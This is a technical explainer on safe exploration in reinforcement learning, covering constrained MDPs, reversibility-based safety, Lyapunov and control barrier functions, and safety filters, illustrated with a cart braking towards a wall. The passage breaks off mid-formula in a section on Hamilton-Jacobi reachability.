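# Safe exploration methods and what they assume about dynamics and danger

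## What safe exploration asks for and why it cannot start from nothing

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error without making a mistake that nobody can repair. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to behave by acting and observing what follows. A program learning chess can lose a million games without doing any damage, but a program learning to fly a helicopter can destroy it with one serious mistake.

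*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review covering both control engineering and machine learning, reports that the literature on this problem grew from tens of publications to over a thousand in a few years. The methods differ greatly in how they work, but before the first trial each needs a model of how the world responds, a list of what to avoid, a way of behaving that already works, or someone to ask. A short calculation about a choice between two untried actions explains why, but it requires a few definitions first.

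### Learning by trial and error

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard setup. An agent (the learner) interacts with an environment (everything outside it). At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The dynamics are the rule, deterministic or probabilistic, that gives the next state from the current state and action. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent aims to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. Control engineers study the same setup, but they call the agent a controller and the environment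 a plant, and they use a cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed.

One example is a cart rolling towards a wall. Its state is its distance d to the wall and its speed v. Its actions are degrees of throttle and brake, up to a maximum braking b. The cart might be rewarded for getting close to the wall quickly, as a robot that fetches boxes stacked there would be. The dynamics are ordinary mechanics plus the effects of the floor and the brake pads.

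An agent that knew the dynamics and the rewards could compute the best policy without trying anything, at least when there are few states and actions. Usually it knows neither and has to collect data by acting. An agent that always takes the action it currently rates best may never find a better one, so it needs to try others now and then. The simplest rule for doing this is ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy). With ε set to 0.1, the agent takes its best-rated action 90% of the time and a random other action 10% of the time (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

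In Murphy's version of the rule, every action has a probability of at least ε divided by the number of actions at every step. This minimum keeps the agent learning, but it also means the agent keeps risking dangerous actions. Suppose one of ten actions is fatal and ε is 0.1. The agent then has at least a 1% chance of taking the fatal action at each step, so its chance of avoiding that action for 1,000 steps is at most 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Shrinking ε over time, a common refinement, lowers the risk late in training, when the agent knows the most, but leaves it high at the start.

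Exploring with more purpose does not by itself make exploration safer. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes how the algorithm R-max adds a bonus, equal to the largest reward available anywhere, to every action whose results it does not yet know well, so the agent heads for whatever it understands least. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda that includes safe exploration, observes that neither ε-greedy nor R-max tries to avoid danger, and that exploration with a consistent plan could do more harm than random actions. For example, isolated random jabs at the cart's throttle mostly cancel out, but holding one of them for ten seconds drives the cart into the wall.

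### Safe while learning, or only safe once trained

Two carts can finish training with the same policy even if one hit the wall 300 times, all in its first week, and the other never hit it. Testing the finished carts would not reveal this difference. The collisions don't matter if the cart is in a simulator, but they matter greatly if it is carrying a passenger.

The literature uses "safe" to describe behavior during learning, during deployment, or both. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the field as learning policies with high expected return where it matters to perform reasonably or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Readers therefore have to check which of these a claim of safety covers. Safe exploration requires safety during learning. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates this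 aim with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) tolerates poor performance during learning, because the agent will improve, but requires the agent to stay safe in every episode (one run of the task from start to finish), including the first, when it knows least. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) points out that its algorithms produce good policies only in the long run, and that the earlier policies may break the machine.

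*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, measures this distinction by scoring each algorithm on three numbers: how well the final policy does the task, how well it respects the safety limits, and the average safety cost over the whole of training, called the cost rate. The cost rate would distinguish the two carts. But an average suits harms that can be added up, and it can make a rare catastrophe look negligible, since a single fatal crash in a million steps gives a cost rate of one in a million.

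### Heaven or Hell

A toy problem shows that even a very good learning algorithm cannot keep to the strict standard if it starts with no information. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) uses this problem to show why learning guarantees need conditions, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

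The agent starts in a state with two actions, neither of which it has tried. One leads to Heaven, where it collects a reward of 1 at every step for ever, and the other leads to Hell, where it collects 0 for ever. Hell is a trap, the technical term for a state from which the agent cannot return to good outcomes. The agent cannot tell the two actions apart in advance, and each is equally likely to lead to Heaven.

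Theorists score a learner by its regret, the gap between the reward the best policy would collect over T steps and the reward the learner collects. A good learning algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Now let the agent pick the left-hand action with probability p. Its chance of reaching Heaven is

½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½,

and p has dropped out. Whatever the agent does, its expected reward is at most T/2, the best policy earns about T, and the expected regret is at least T/2. The average loss per step stays at one half however long the agent lives.

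That calculation does not depend on the learner's skill. Osband and Van Roy note that the agent can know the entire structure of the problem, except which action is which, and still do no better. More data would help, but the agent gets its first informative observation one step after the choice that mattered. The result does not depend on the even odds either. Even if we assign no odds to the two possibilities, for any p there is still an arrangement of the actions that gives the agent at least an even chance of Hell.

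Suppose the agent can avoid choosing between the two actions by taking a third, waiting, which gives a reward of 0.3 per step. An agent that waits forever stays out of Hell, but its regret is 0.7 per step compared with an agent that went to Heaven. Plaut and colleagues describe the general problem. An unexplored action might lead to paradise, so the agent cannot neglect it, but it might also lead to disaster, so the agent cannot risk it. An agent willing to do nothing useful can easily avoid disaster, but only if someone has told it that waiting is harmless. Otherwise, waiting is another untried action, and the agent faces the same problem as before.

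Another way out is to change the scoring. Some theory judges a learner only by how well it does from wherever it now stands. By that measure, Plaut and colleagues observe, an agent that has walked into Hell counts as a success, since all actions there are equally good and it is taking one of them. This rescues the theorem and leaves the agent in Hell. ("Asymptotic optimality", a well-known standard for learners, belongs to this family, and *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) presents its own theorem as a fundamental negative result for safe exploration.)

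The real world seldom offers two options that an agent has no way to tell apart. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* asks whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and answering takes very little knowledge of tigers. Heaven or Hell shows that an agent cannot learn both safely and successfully from total ignorance, but it leaves open how much the agent must know and what kind of knowledge it needs. Methods of safe exploration disagree about both.

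### What breaks the tie

Plaut and colleagues group the assumptions in the literature into three types: all errors are recoverable, the agent has prior knowledge, or the agent can get outside help.

Most learning theory assumes that errors are recoverable. Sometimes it assumes a reset, where someone puts the agent back at the start after each episode, so a trap can hold the agent only until the episode ends. Sometimes the assumption concerns the structure of the MDP. In a "communicating" MDP, for instance, some policy leads from any state to any other, so there are no traps. Papers differ on what "ergodic" means. Moldovan and Abbeel use it for this same property, while Osband and Van Roy reserve it for the much stronger condition that every policy leads from any state to any other.

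Moldovan and Abbeel complain that authors present the condition, under either name, as a harmless technicality, when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. A helicopter cannot recover from a crash, and a skier who goes down into a valley with no lift cannot get back up. Plaut and colleagues add that a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Training only in a laboratory can make errors recoverable, but in their view a sufficiently general agent will meet situations in the world that the laboratory never contained, and the problem of irrecoverable errors will then return at a worse time.

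Prior knowledge lets the agent distinguish between actions it hasn't tried. This knowledge is often a rule that an engineer writes by hand. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a robot helicopter with a fixed routine that overrides the learner and gains height whenever the ground is too close. Such rules work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. An agent that runs a power grid can fail in many ways, and nobody is sure they have listed them all.

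Outside help here means a mentor who, when asked, shows the agent what to do in the current state. The agent can then learn which action leads to Hell without taking it. Plaut and colleagues prove that such an agent can come close to its mentor's performance while asking less and less often. They do not claim to solve the Heaven or Hell problem without assumptions, since they assume a mentor where other papers assume resets or maps.

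Many methods draw on more than one family. For example, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues uses prior knowledge, in the form of an initial safe policy, and learns in episodes with a fresh start after each.

### Four inputs and a cart that has to stop

Brunke and colleagues state that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem setup. Judging a method therefore requires examining its inputs. Apart from a mentor, four inputs recur across methods, and the cart needs all of them.

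Start with a dynamics model, a written or learned approximation of the dynamics that predicts what an action will do. A cart at speed v that brakes at a constant rate b stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers

v²/(2b)

metres. At 10 m/s, brakes that deliver 5 m/s² stop it in 10 m. Brakes that deliver 4 m/s² need 12.5 m. A fifth off the braking adds a quarter to the distance, and the absolute gap widens with the square of the speed: at 20 m/s the two figures are 40 m and 50 m.

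Suppose the cart is 11 m from the wall at 10 m/s and brakes as hard as it can. If b is 5, it stops with a metre to spare. If b is 4, it hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s, and the crash was already certain when the cart was still 11 m away. A model therefore has to include the possible error in its estimates, for example by giving b as "5, give or take 1" rather than just 5. Berkenkamp and colleagues split the dynamics into a known part, from physics, and an unknown error that the agent learns from measurements. They require the learned model to be calibrated, which means that its error bounds contain the true dynamics with a stated probability.

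The unsafe set contains the states that the agent must never enter. For the cart, it is easy to write down as contact with the wall at any speed above zero. Decisions depend on the safe set, which contains the states from which some available policy can still keep the agent out of the unsafe set. For the cart, these are the states in which d is greater than v²/(2b), and the set shrinks if the brakes turn out worse than the model predicts. In other applications, the unsafe set is harder to define. Ray and colleagues want recommender systems that do not expose people to psychologically harmful material, but no sensor measures how close a system is to doing so. Researchers often express such limits as a running cost with a budget, using a constrained MDP.

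The cart also needs a safe place to start and a safe fallback when safety is uncertain. Its fallback is full braking, which works only from inside the safe set. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume an initial policy that keeps the system stable within some small region, but warn that it is unsafe elsewhere. Wendl and colleagues assume a cautious policy, from old data or a simulator, that can take over before the agent uses up its safety budget.

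Smoothness, or similarity between states, is the assumption readers most easily overlook, because it looks like a technicality. Berkenkamp and colleagues call safe learning of this kind "impossible without further assumptions", and give the example of a system with jumps, where a slight change of policy can cause drastically different behaviour. They therefore require the dynamics to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that between any two points, the output changes by at most a fixed constant L times the distance between them. Moldovan and Abbeel argue similarly from probability theory that an agent has to be able to learn about states before it visits them, so its uncertainties about different states must be linked. Plaut and colleagues assume that knowledge carries over between states in proportion to their closeness. Without an assumption of this sort, an agent can find out that a state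 is bad only by entering it.

In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues needed a calibrated model, smooth dynamics and a safe starting policy. In 2026, Wendl and colleagues proved safety for an algorithm that runs on real hardware, but their proof still needs all three, along with known limits on how fast the dynamics can change and how complicated they can be.

Given the four inputs, the cart can explore. Suppose the operator knows only that b is between 4 and 5. The agent goes 40 m from the wall, rolls at 2 m/s and brakes hard. It stops in 0.4 m if b is 5 and in 0.5 m if b is 4, so the operator can find b by measuring the stopping distance, with no risk to anyone. Moldovan and Abbeel describe novice pilots of model helicopters doing much the same. The pilots repeatedly lift the helicopter just off the ground and set it down, staying low enough that it would still land safely if they switched it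 off. But the cart's result at 2 m/s applies to braking at 10 m/s near the wall only if the brakes behave the same at both speeds and the floor is the same in both places. If there were a wet patch three metres from the wall, the inference would be wrong, and the operator could not discover this from any number of slow stops 40 m from the wall.

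## Stating what counts as unsafe

The wet patch is a gap in the operator's knowledge of the dynamics. Operators can also describe danger incompletely. If the unsafe set contains only contact with the wall, the algorithm treats a cart running over somebody's foot as safe.

Safe exploration methods describe danger in four main ways. The designer can specify the unsafe states or a logical rule about them. The designer can also assign penalties to harmful events and limit the total. People can supply examples of failure for the agent to generalize from. Or the designer can forbid the agent to go anywhere it can't come back from, without specifying individual hazards.

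### Writing the hazards down

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes the usual forms of safety constraints for physical systems. A box constraint keeps each state variable inside an interval, such as a speed between 0 and 10 m/s. A polytope constraint uses several linear inequalities, which can link variables. Designers then exclude obstacles from the region these constraints allow.

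One useful constraint for the cart is v < 0.8d, where v is its speed in m/s and d is its distance from the wall in metres. At any speed up to 10 m/s, a cart that satisfies this constraint can stop before the wall even if its brakes slow it by only 4 m/s². Choosing the value 0.8 requires some knowledge of the brakes. The simpler constraint d > 0 doesn't, but it still holds when the cart can no longer stop in time. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore distinguishes states that satisfy the written constraints now from states where the policy will continue to satisfy them.

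Some rules concern sequences of states. Temporal logic adds words such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic, so a designer can require the cart to stay below 1 m/s until the gate is open. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) turns an "always" rule into a cost by adding 1 for each state that breaks it. A total of zero means the rule held throughout.

Even a complete list of states can be the wrong way to specify what is unsafe. Moldovan and Abbeel give a small example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one use the same state and action but differ in how often they take the risk. If a worn bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing on each crossing, one crossing may be acceptable, but 300 crossings have about a 95% chance of bringing it down. Neither "safe" nor "unsafe" describes the bridge well unless the state also includes a count of crossings.

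The more common problem is that the rule omits a hazard, as when the cart's designer accounted for the wall but not for people's feet. Exploration makes this worse because an agent that seeks out unfamiliar states will tend to find the ones its designer never considered. Plaut and colleagues cite work that avoids this problem by assuming the agent knows from the start exactly which actions cause catastrophe. A written rule also depends on sensors. A laser rangefinder can measure through a glass wall, so the measured distance d can be 30 m when the cart hits the glass.

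### Charging for harm

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a second signal, a cost c, alongside the reward r. The agent has to solve

maximize E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γ_cᵗ cₜ] ≤ ξ.

Here E is the average over everything random, including the starting state, and ξ is the limit. The discount factors γ and γ_c, usually slightly below 1, make later rewards and costs count for less. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the popularity of this form by its resemblance to the ordinary reward objective, which lets researchers reuse existing algorithms. The usual method, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, is to maximize

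J_r − λ(J_c − ξ),

where J_r and J_c are the two averages above and λ is a price per unit of cost. The algorithm raises the price while the agent is over the limit and lowers it while the agent is under. Learning this way can be cheap. Liu and Li (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove that if small violations are acceptable, it is no harder than learning with no constraint at all.

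Suppose a crash has a cost of 1, there is no discounting, an episode ends when the cart crashes, and the limit is 0.01 crashes per episode. A policy that crashes once in every 100 episodes meets this limit exactly, yet it crashes about 100 times over 10,000 training episodes. To keep the expected number of crashes over all of training to 0.01, the limit would have to be one in a million per episode.

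That calculation is optimistic because it assumes the agent respects the limit from its first episode. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, point out that standard methods typically guarantee compliance only in the long run, after a possibly unbounded number of violations.

An average can also hide which starting states are dangerous and when crashes happen. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) objects to averaging over starting states. If 1% of episodes begin on a wet floor, a cart that always crashes there and never crashes elsewhere has an expected cost of only 0.01, even though a passenger who boards on the wet floor will always crash. Discounting is worse because it can hide a crash that happens in every episode. With γ_c at 0.99, a crash at step 500 contributes 0.99^500, or about 0.007, so a cart that crashes at step 500 of every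 episode is within the limit.

Castellano and colleagues use a toy problem to show how widely damage can vary around its average. Going left earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. If the agent may never exceed 5 units of damage, its best policy is to go left five times and then right. If the limit of 5 applies only to the average, the best policy that ignores its own history goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. The average damage is again 5, but a sixth of episodes have none and about 16% have 10 or more. To obey the strict limit, the agent must track how much more damage it is allowed, so Castellano and colleagues add that amount to the state.

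An expected-cost limit can still bound the probability of a crash. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe event can't exceed the expected number of them, so an undiscounted limit of 0.01 expected crashes per episode means that at most 1% of episodes contain one. A limit of zero rules out crashes altogether, because costs can't be negative and so can't cancel out. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue for a limit of zero whenever the cost represents a catastrophe. They think positive limits, such as the 25 common in the benchmark suite Safety Gymnasium, suit wear and tear or battery use. But their guarantee applies to the policy that training eventually produces, and they assume that training happens where accidents can be contained.

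They need that assumption because an agent that doesn't know the cost function, and has no other source of information about it, learns which actions are unsafe by taking them. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) states that unsafe events are unavoidable when its agent trains without a model. In the paper's simplest setting, the agent tries actions and permanently discards any action at its first accident. It never discards a harmless action, and it eventually discards every dangerous one, after one accident each. If an action does damage with probability μ, the first accident takes 1/μ tries on average, so an action that does damage once in 1,000 tries will look harmless for a long time.

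Delayed costs slow this down further. If damage appears several steps after the action that caused it, the agent first learns that the last state was bad, then the state before it, and so on back to that action. Castellano and colleagues prove a bound on the number of samples needed that grows in proportion to L + 1, where L is the longest such delay. All of this assumes that the cost signal registers the harm. If a cart's only contact switch is on its front bumper, it can scrape its side along a shelf and record zero cost.

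### Using failures that people recognize

People can often recognize a failure that they couldn't define. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a person watches an agent play video games and blocks catastrophic actions before they take effect. A classifier called the Blocker learns from these decisions, so it doesn't need a catastrophe to occur to learn which actions to block. In *Space Invaders*, it replaces a catastrophic shot with the same movement without firing. But the method needs a supervisor who can foresee a catastrophe and react in time.

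An alternative is to learn what is unsafe from past data. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) gives a robot recorded examples of failures before it begins its own trials. The examples can come from demonstrations under human supervision or from the robot's earlier work on other tasks, and each needs only a yes-or-no label, which is easier to provide than a graded penalty. The accidents still happen, but earlier and ideally where they do little damage. This works well for a robot that might tip over a milk carton, but not for failures too harmful to demonstrate.

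Labels can miss things for the same reasons that cost signals do. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) describe camera-equipped robots whose failure classifiers are trained on labels that mark only visible failures, such as a bag that has spilled its contents. A carton leaking inside a closed cupboard would not count as a failure. The researchers also object that such labels fix the meaning of failure in advance. A robot that sweeps a table may have to keep objects out of one area today and gather them there tomorrow, so users of their system supply a picture of what to avoid.

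Sometimes only the run as a whole is labelled safe or unsafe. For example, someone who finds a dented crate at the end of a shift knows that something went wrong, but not at which step. *TraCeS* (2025) learns from such labels how to divide the blame among individual steps. It doesn't claim to recover each step's true cost, because many divisions fit the same labels. If the damage appears only after someone has labelled the run safe, the training data will contain a false label.

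### Going only where there is a way back

A skier can avoid a valley with no lift without knowing what is down there. Moldovan and Abbeel build their definition of safety on this idea. Their agent explores from a home state s₀ under an outbound policy π_o. At a random time T, somebody recalls it, and it switches to a return policy π_r. The outbound policy is δ-safe if some return policy satisfies

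E_β [ E_{s₀,π_o} [ E_{S_T,π_r} [ B ] ] ] ≥ δ.

B is 1 if the agent gets home and 0 if it never does. The innermost average is therefore the chance of getting home from S_T, the agent's state when it is recalled. The middle average is over the possible values of S_T. The outer average is over the possible dynamics, weighted by their probabilities under the agent's belief, β. If δ is 0.98, the agent must have at least a 98% chance of getting home.

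A single best-guess model can't replace the belief. Suppose the way home leads through a door that is either unlocked or permanently locked, with even odds. In a model that averages the two possibilities, each push opens the door half the time, so ten pushes would succeed 99.9% of the time, but the true chance is 50%. The existence of a way home isn't enough either. If one of two corridors leads home, the other leads into a pit and the agent can't tell which is which, a safe route certainly exists, but going to where the corridors start is still a bad idea.

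Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore plan with the average dynamics and subtract a penalty for each uncertain transition, large enough that the estimate never overstates the chance of return. This can make the agent too cautious. In one small test world, the method overestimated the risk by a factor of two.

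The method was tested on a simulated Mars rover that could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5. An ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater, having reduced uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 on an entropy measure. The method reduced it by 7,680 with δ at 0.98 and by 35,975 with δ at 0.70. Planning with the average dynamics alone did as badly as ignoring safety. A δ of 1 was impossible, so every setting that allowed the rover to explore carried some risk of losing it.

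The designer didn't have to list craters as a hazard, but did need a good deal of knowledge about the dynamics. The rover had a prior map from orbital images and information about which slopes it could climb. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) says the method's main assumption is that the agent has a way, in advance, to compute the dynamics from features it can observe, such as height.

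The definition also misses two kinds of harm. The first is harm that can be undone. If a cart knocks over a worker and rolls back to its starting point, and the worker recovers in six weeks, everything has returned to its original state. The formula has no term for the six weeks of injury, so B is still 1. The second is harm to things outside the modelled state. The rover's state is its position on a grid, so it could crush a unique fossil on the way out and still return to exactly the state it left.

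Adding more variables to the state helps only up to a point. Plaut and colleagues observe that in the real world an agent will probably never see exactly the same state twice. If the state included the time, wheel wear and footprints, the agent could never return to an earlier state. Someone has to choose which changes matter (a deleted database, say, but not a new line in a log file), and that choice amounts to listing the hazards. Requiring reversibility also rules out good changes that are permanent, such as entering Heaven in the Heaven or Hell problem.

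### Choosing a specification

A designer can choose by working through these questions for each harm separately:

1. How many occurrences are tolerable over the whole of training? If the number is above zero, use a cost with a limit, and divide that number by the number of episodes to set it. Ten scrapes in 10,000 episodes means a limit of 0.001, without discounting. The algorithm must also keep to the limit during training.
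2. If the number is zero, can someone define the harm in terms of quantities that the sensors measure? If so, write a rule, then look for ways in which the readings could stay normal during an accident.
3. If people can only recognize the harm, can they do so before it happens, or do records of past failures exist? If so, use labels, and wait long enough for late damage to show before marking any run as safe.
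4. If nobody can list the hazards, is there a trustworthy model of where the agent's actions lead? If so, require a way back, and name the other things besides the agent that must also be recoverable.

The answers can be combined. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a rover that starts with a few places the operator knows to be safe and enters others only if it expects them to meet a safety threshold and can return from them. If a harm is intolerable and none of the four questions produces a usable specification, the agent has no constraint to obey, and the trials should not take place on the real system.

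## Lyapunov and barrier functions and what they demand of the dynamics

An agent that knows which states are unsafe still has to work out which of its present actions will lead to one. For the cart, this takes only a little algebra, which shows that it can still stop if d is greater than v²/(2b). Most machines have no such formula, and they have too many possible futures to check one by one. Control engineers instead assign a number to each state and check how that number changes over a single step. If the change has the right sign at every state in a region, the system never leaves that region. Lyapunov functions and barrier functions are the two main versions of this idea. Both depend on the dynamics, because checking a step requires knowing where it leads.

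### Lyapunov functions

A ball rolling around a bowl loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom. A Lyapunov function plays the part of the energy for systems that may have nothing to do with balls. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, define it as a function V that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and never increases while the system runs under its policy. That alone doesn't prove that the system reaches the target, since V could get stuck at some positive value. The usual requirement for a system that moves in steps is therefore stricter:

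V(x_{k+1}) − V(x_k) ≤ −α(‖x_k − x*‖).

Here x_k is the state at step k, x* is the target, and α is a function that is zero at zero and grows with distance. V must decrease at every step until the system reaches x*.

This decrease condition rarely holds everywhere, because motors and brakes have limits. Suppose it holds throughout a level set, the set of states where V is at most c. From any state in the set, the next value of V is lower and therefore still below c, so the next state is also in the set and the condition applies again. The system therefore never leaves, and V keeps falling towards zero. A set from which every path ends at the target is called a region of attraction. The argument would fail for a region that isn't a level set. In a square region, for example, V could decrease while the system left through one side, into states where nobody had checked the condition.

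The simplest example has one state variable x, which should be zero, and moves by the rule

x′ = ax + u,

where x′ is the next state and u is the agent's push. If a is greater than 1, errors grow by themselves, as they do for a broomstick balanced on a palm. The policy is u = −x, but the motor is weak, so u can't go beyond plus or minus 1. Take V = x². While |x| is at most 1, the next state is (a − 1)x, which is closer to zero for any a between 1 and 2. Beyond that the push is stuck at its maximum. For positive x the next state is ax − 1, which is smaller than x only if (a − 1)x is less than 1. The region of attraction is therefore

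|x| < 1/(a − 1).

The region is |x| < 5 if a is 1.2, but only |x| < 1.67 if a is 1.6. An engineer who believes a is 1.2 when it is really 1.6 will think x = 3 is comfortably safe, and will expect the system to go through 2.6, 2.12, 1.54 and 0.85 on its way to zero. It will actually go to 3.8, 5.08, 7.13 and 10.4. No policy could prevent this, because the motor is already pushing as hard as it can. The estimate of a was only 25% too low, but the region depends on a − 1, and the estimate of that was a third of the true value.

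Inside a correct region of attraction, an agent can explore quite freely. Kushwaha and Biron trace the use of Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning back to Perkins and Barto in 2002, who used a Lyapunov function to design several controllers and let the agent learn when to switch between them. The safety guarantee covered every pattern of switching, so the agent could try any pattern, including random ones.

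A Lyapunov function is a clumsy tool for safety, however. First, the level set must contain no unsafe states, but the definition doesn't ensure this. Second, *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) points out that the decrease condition also confines the system to every smaller level set it enters. A cart that had once come close to its parking spot could never drive off again, whereas an agent that explores has to be able to move outwards.

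### Barrier functions

A barrier function h is at least zero on the safe set and negative outside it. Ames and colleagues trace the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays in such a set exactly when h is not falling anywhere on the boundary, where h = 0. The modern condition covers the inside of the set too:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is again zero at zero and increasing. The simplest choice is α(h) = κh, with κ a positive constant. Then h can fall by at most a fraction κ of its current value per second, so it never drops below h(0)e^(−κt) and never reaches zero. Deep inside the set the agent can do almost anything, including moving towards the edge, but it must approach the edge more and more slowly.

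The dynamics come in when this becomes a condition on actions. Most work assumes that they are control-affine, which means that the action enters linearly:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

The term f(x) is how the state drifts if the agent does nothing, and g(x) is how strongly each action pushes it. By the chain rule,

dh/dt = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u,

where L_f h is the gradient of h multiplied by f, and L_g h is the gradient of h multiplied by g. The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state, at least one available action makes this sum at least −α(h). Ames and colleagues state the main theorem, which says that any sufficiently smooth policy that always picks such an action keeps the system in the safe set. (The gradient of h must not vanish on the boundary.) The converse also holds for closed and bounded sets: if some policy can keep the system inside, h meets the condition there.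 In that sense the condition is as weak as it could be.

Many natural-looking functions fail the test, including the cart's distance d. It shrinks at the rate v whatever the brakes are doing at that instant, so if the cart is still moving when d reaches zero, no action can help. For a pendulum balanced upright, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) show in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* that an upright ellipse of permitted angles and speeds fails, while a tilted one passes. Actuator limits also matter. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) describes a simulated cruise control that had to stay 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. With a first barrier function that ignored limits on force, it kept its distance only by accelerating and braking beyond typical comfort limits. A second barrier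 function took a force limit into account.

One way to build a barrier function is to start from an emergency manoeuvre. Ames and colleagues imagine carrying out the manoeuvre from state x and let h(x) be the smallest safety margin that occurs along the way. If the manoeuvre is full braking and the margin is the distance to the wall, the cart covers v²/(2b) before it stops, so

h = d − v²/(2b).

The 2016 paper on quadratic programs uses the same form to keep a car in its lane, replacing d with the distance to the lane's edge and b with the maximum sideways acceleration.

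### Changing an action as little as possible

A barrier function can be the basis of a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces those it judges unsafe. The agent proposes an action u_p, and the filter solves

minimize ½‖u − u_p‖² subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

The filter leaves the proposed action unchanged if it meets the condition and otherwise substitutes the nearest action that does. The learner can use any method, even the ε-greedy rule, which sometimes sets the throttle at random.

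Problems with a squared objective and linear constraints are called quadratic programs, and computers solve small ones very fast. The constraint is linear here only because the dynamics are control-affine. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* mentions controllers of this form that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and scale cars. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) covers the later use of barrier functions on a much faster machine, the VISTA F-16 jet.

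For the cart, let u be the deceleration, so that a negative u means throttle. The distance changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate −u, which gives

dh/dt = −v + vu/b.

With α(h) = κh, the condition works out as

u ≥ b(1 − κh/v),

and the filter simply takes whichever is larger, the agent's proposal or the right-hand side. Let κ be 1 per second, b be 5 m/s² and the speed be 10 m/s. At 40 m from the wall, h is 30 and the right-hand side is −10, so the agent can accelerate if it wants to. At 15 m it has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, at 11 m the minimum is 4.5, and at 10 m it is the full 5.

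Now suppose that the brakes can deliver only 4 m/s². At 11 m and 10 m/s the filter calculates h = 11 − 10 = 1, which indicates that the cart is safe, but the true value is 11 − 12.5 = −1.5. The filter commands 4.5 m/s², the brakes provide 4, and the cart hits the wall at √(10² − 2 × 4 × 11) ≈ 3.5 m/s, the same speed as when it braked without a filter. The filter's value of h stays positive until the cart is 6 m from the wall and still moving at 7.7 m/s. By then the crash has been certain for at least five metres. The quadratic program was solved correctly at every moment, but its model assumed stronger brakes than the cart had.

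Setting b to 4 in the filter would have prevented this. If the brakes could actually deliver 5, the cart would leave some floor unused, as is normal with a cautious model.

### The largest safe set and what it costs to compute

A barrier function built on one manoeuvre doesn't account for others. A cart that can no longer stop in time might still be able to swerve, but h = d − v²/(2b) is based only on braking, so it rules out states where swerving is the only way to avoid a collision. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024) list this among the limitations of barrier functions, noting that designers don't know in advance how large the safe set could be.

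Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from the unsafe set to find the states from which the system can be kept safe. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe this as a game between two players. One chooses actions to keep the system out of the unsafe set, and the other chooses disturbances, such as gusts of wind, to force it in. The second player may react instantly to the first, because a guarantee has to cover the worst possible disturbance for whatever action is chosen.

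The computation goes roughly like this. Lay a grid over the state space and give each cell a value V equal to its distance from the unsafe set, negative for cells inside. Then take one short step back in time. For each cell, find the action that leads to the highest value when the disturbance does its worst, and lower the cell's own value to that figure if it is lower:

V_new(x) = min{ V(x), max over u, min over w, of V(next state) },

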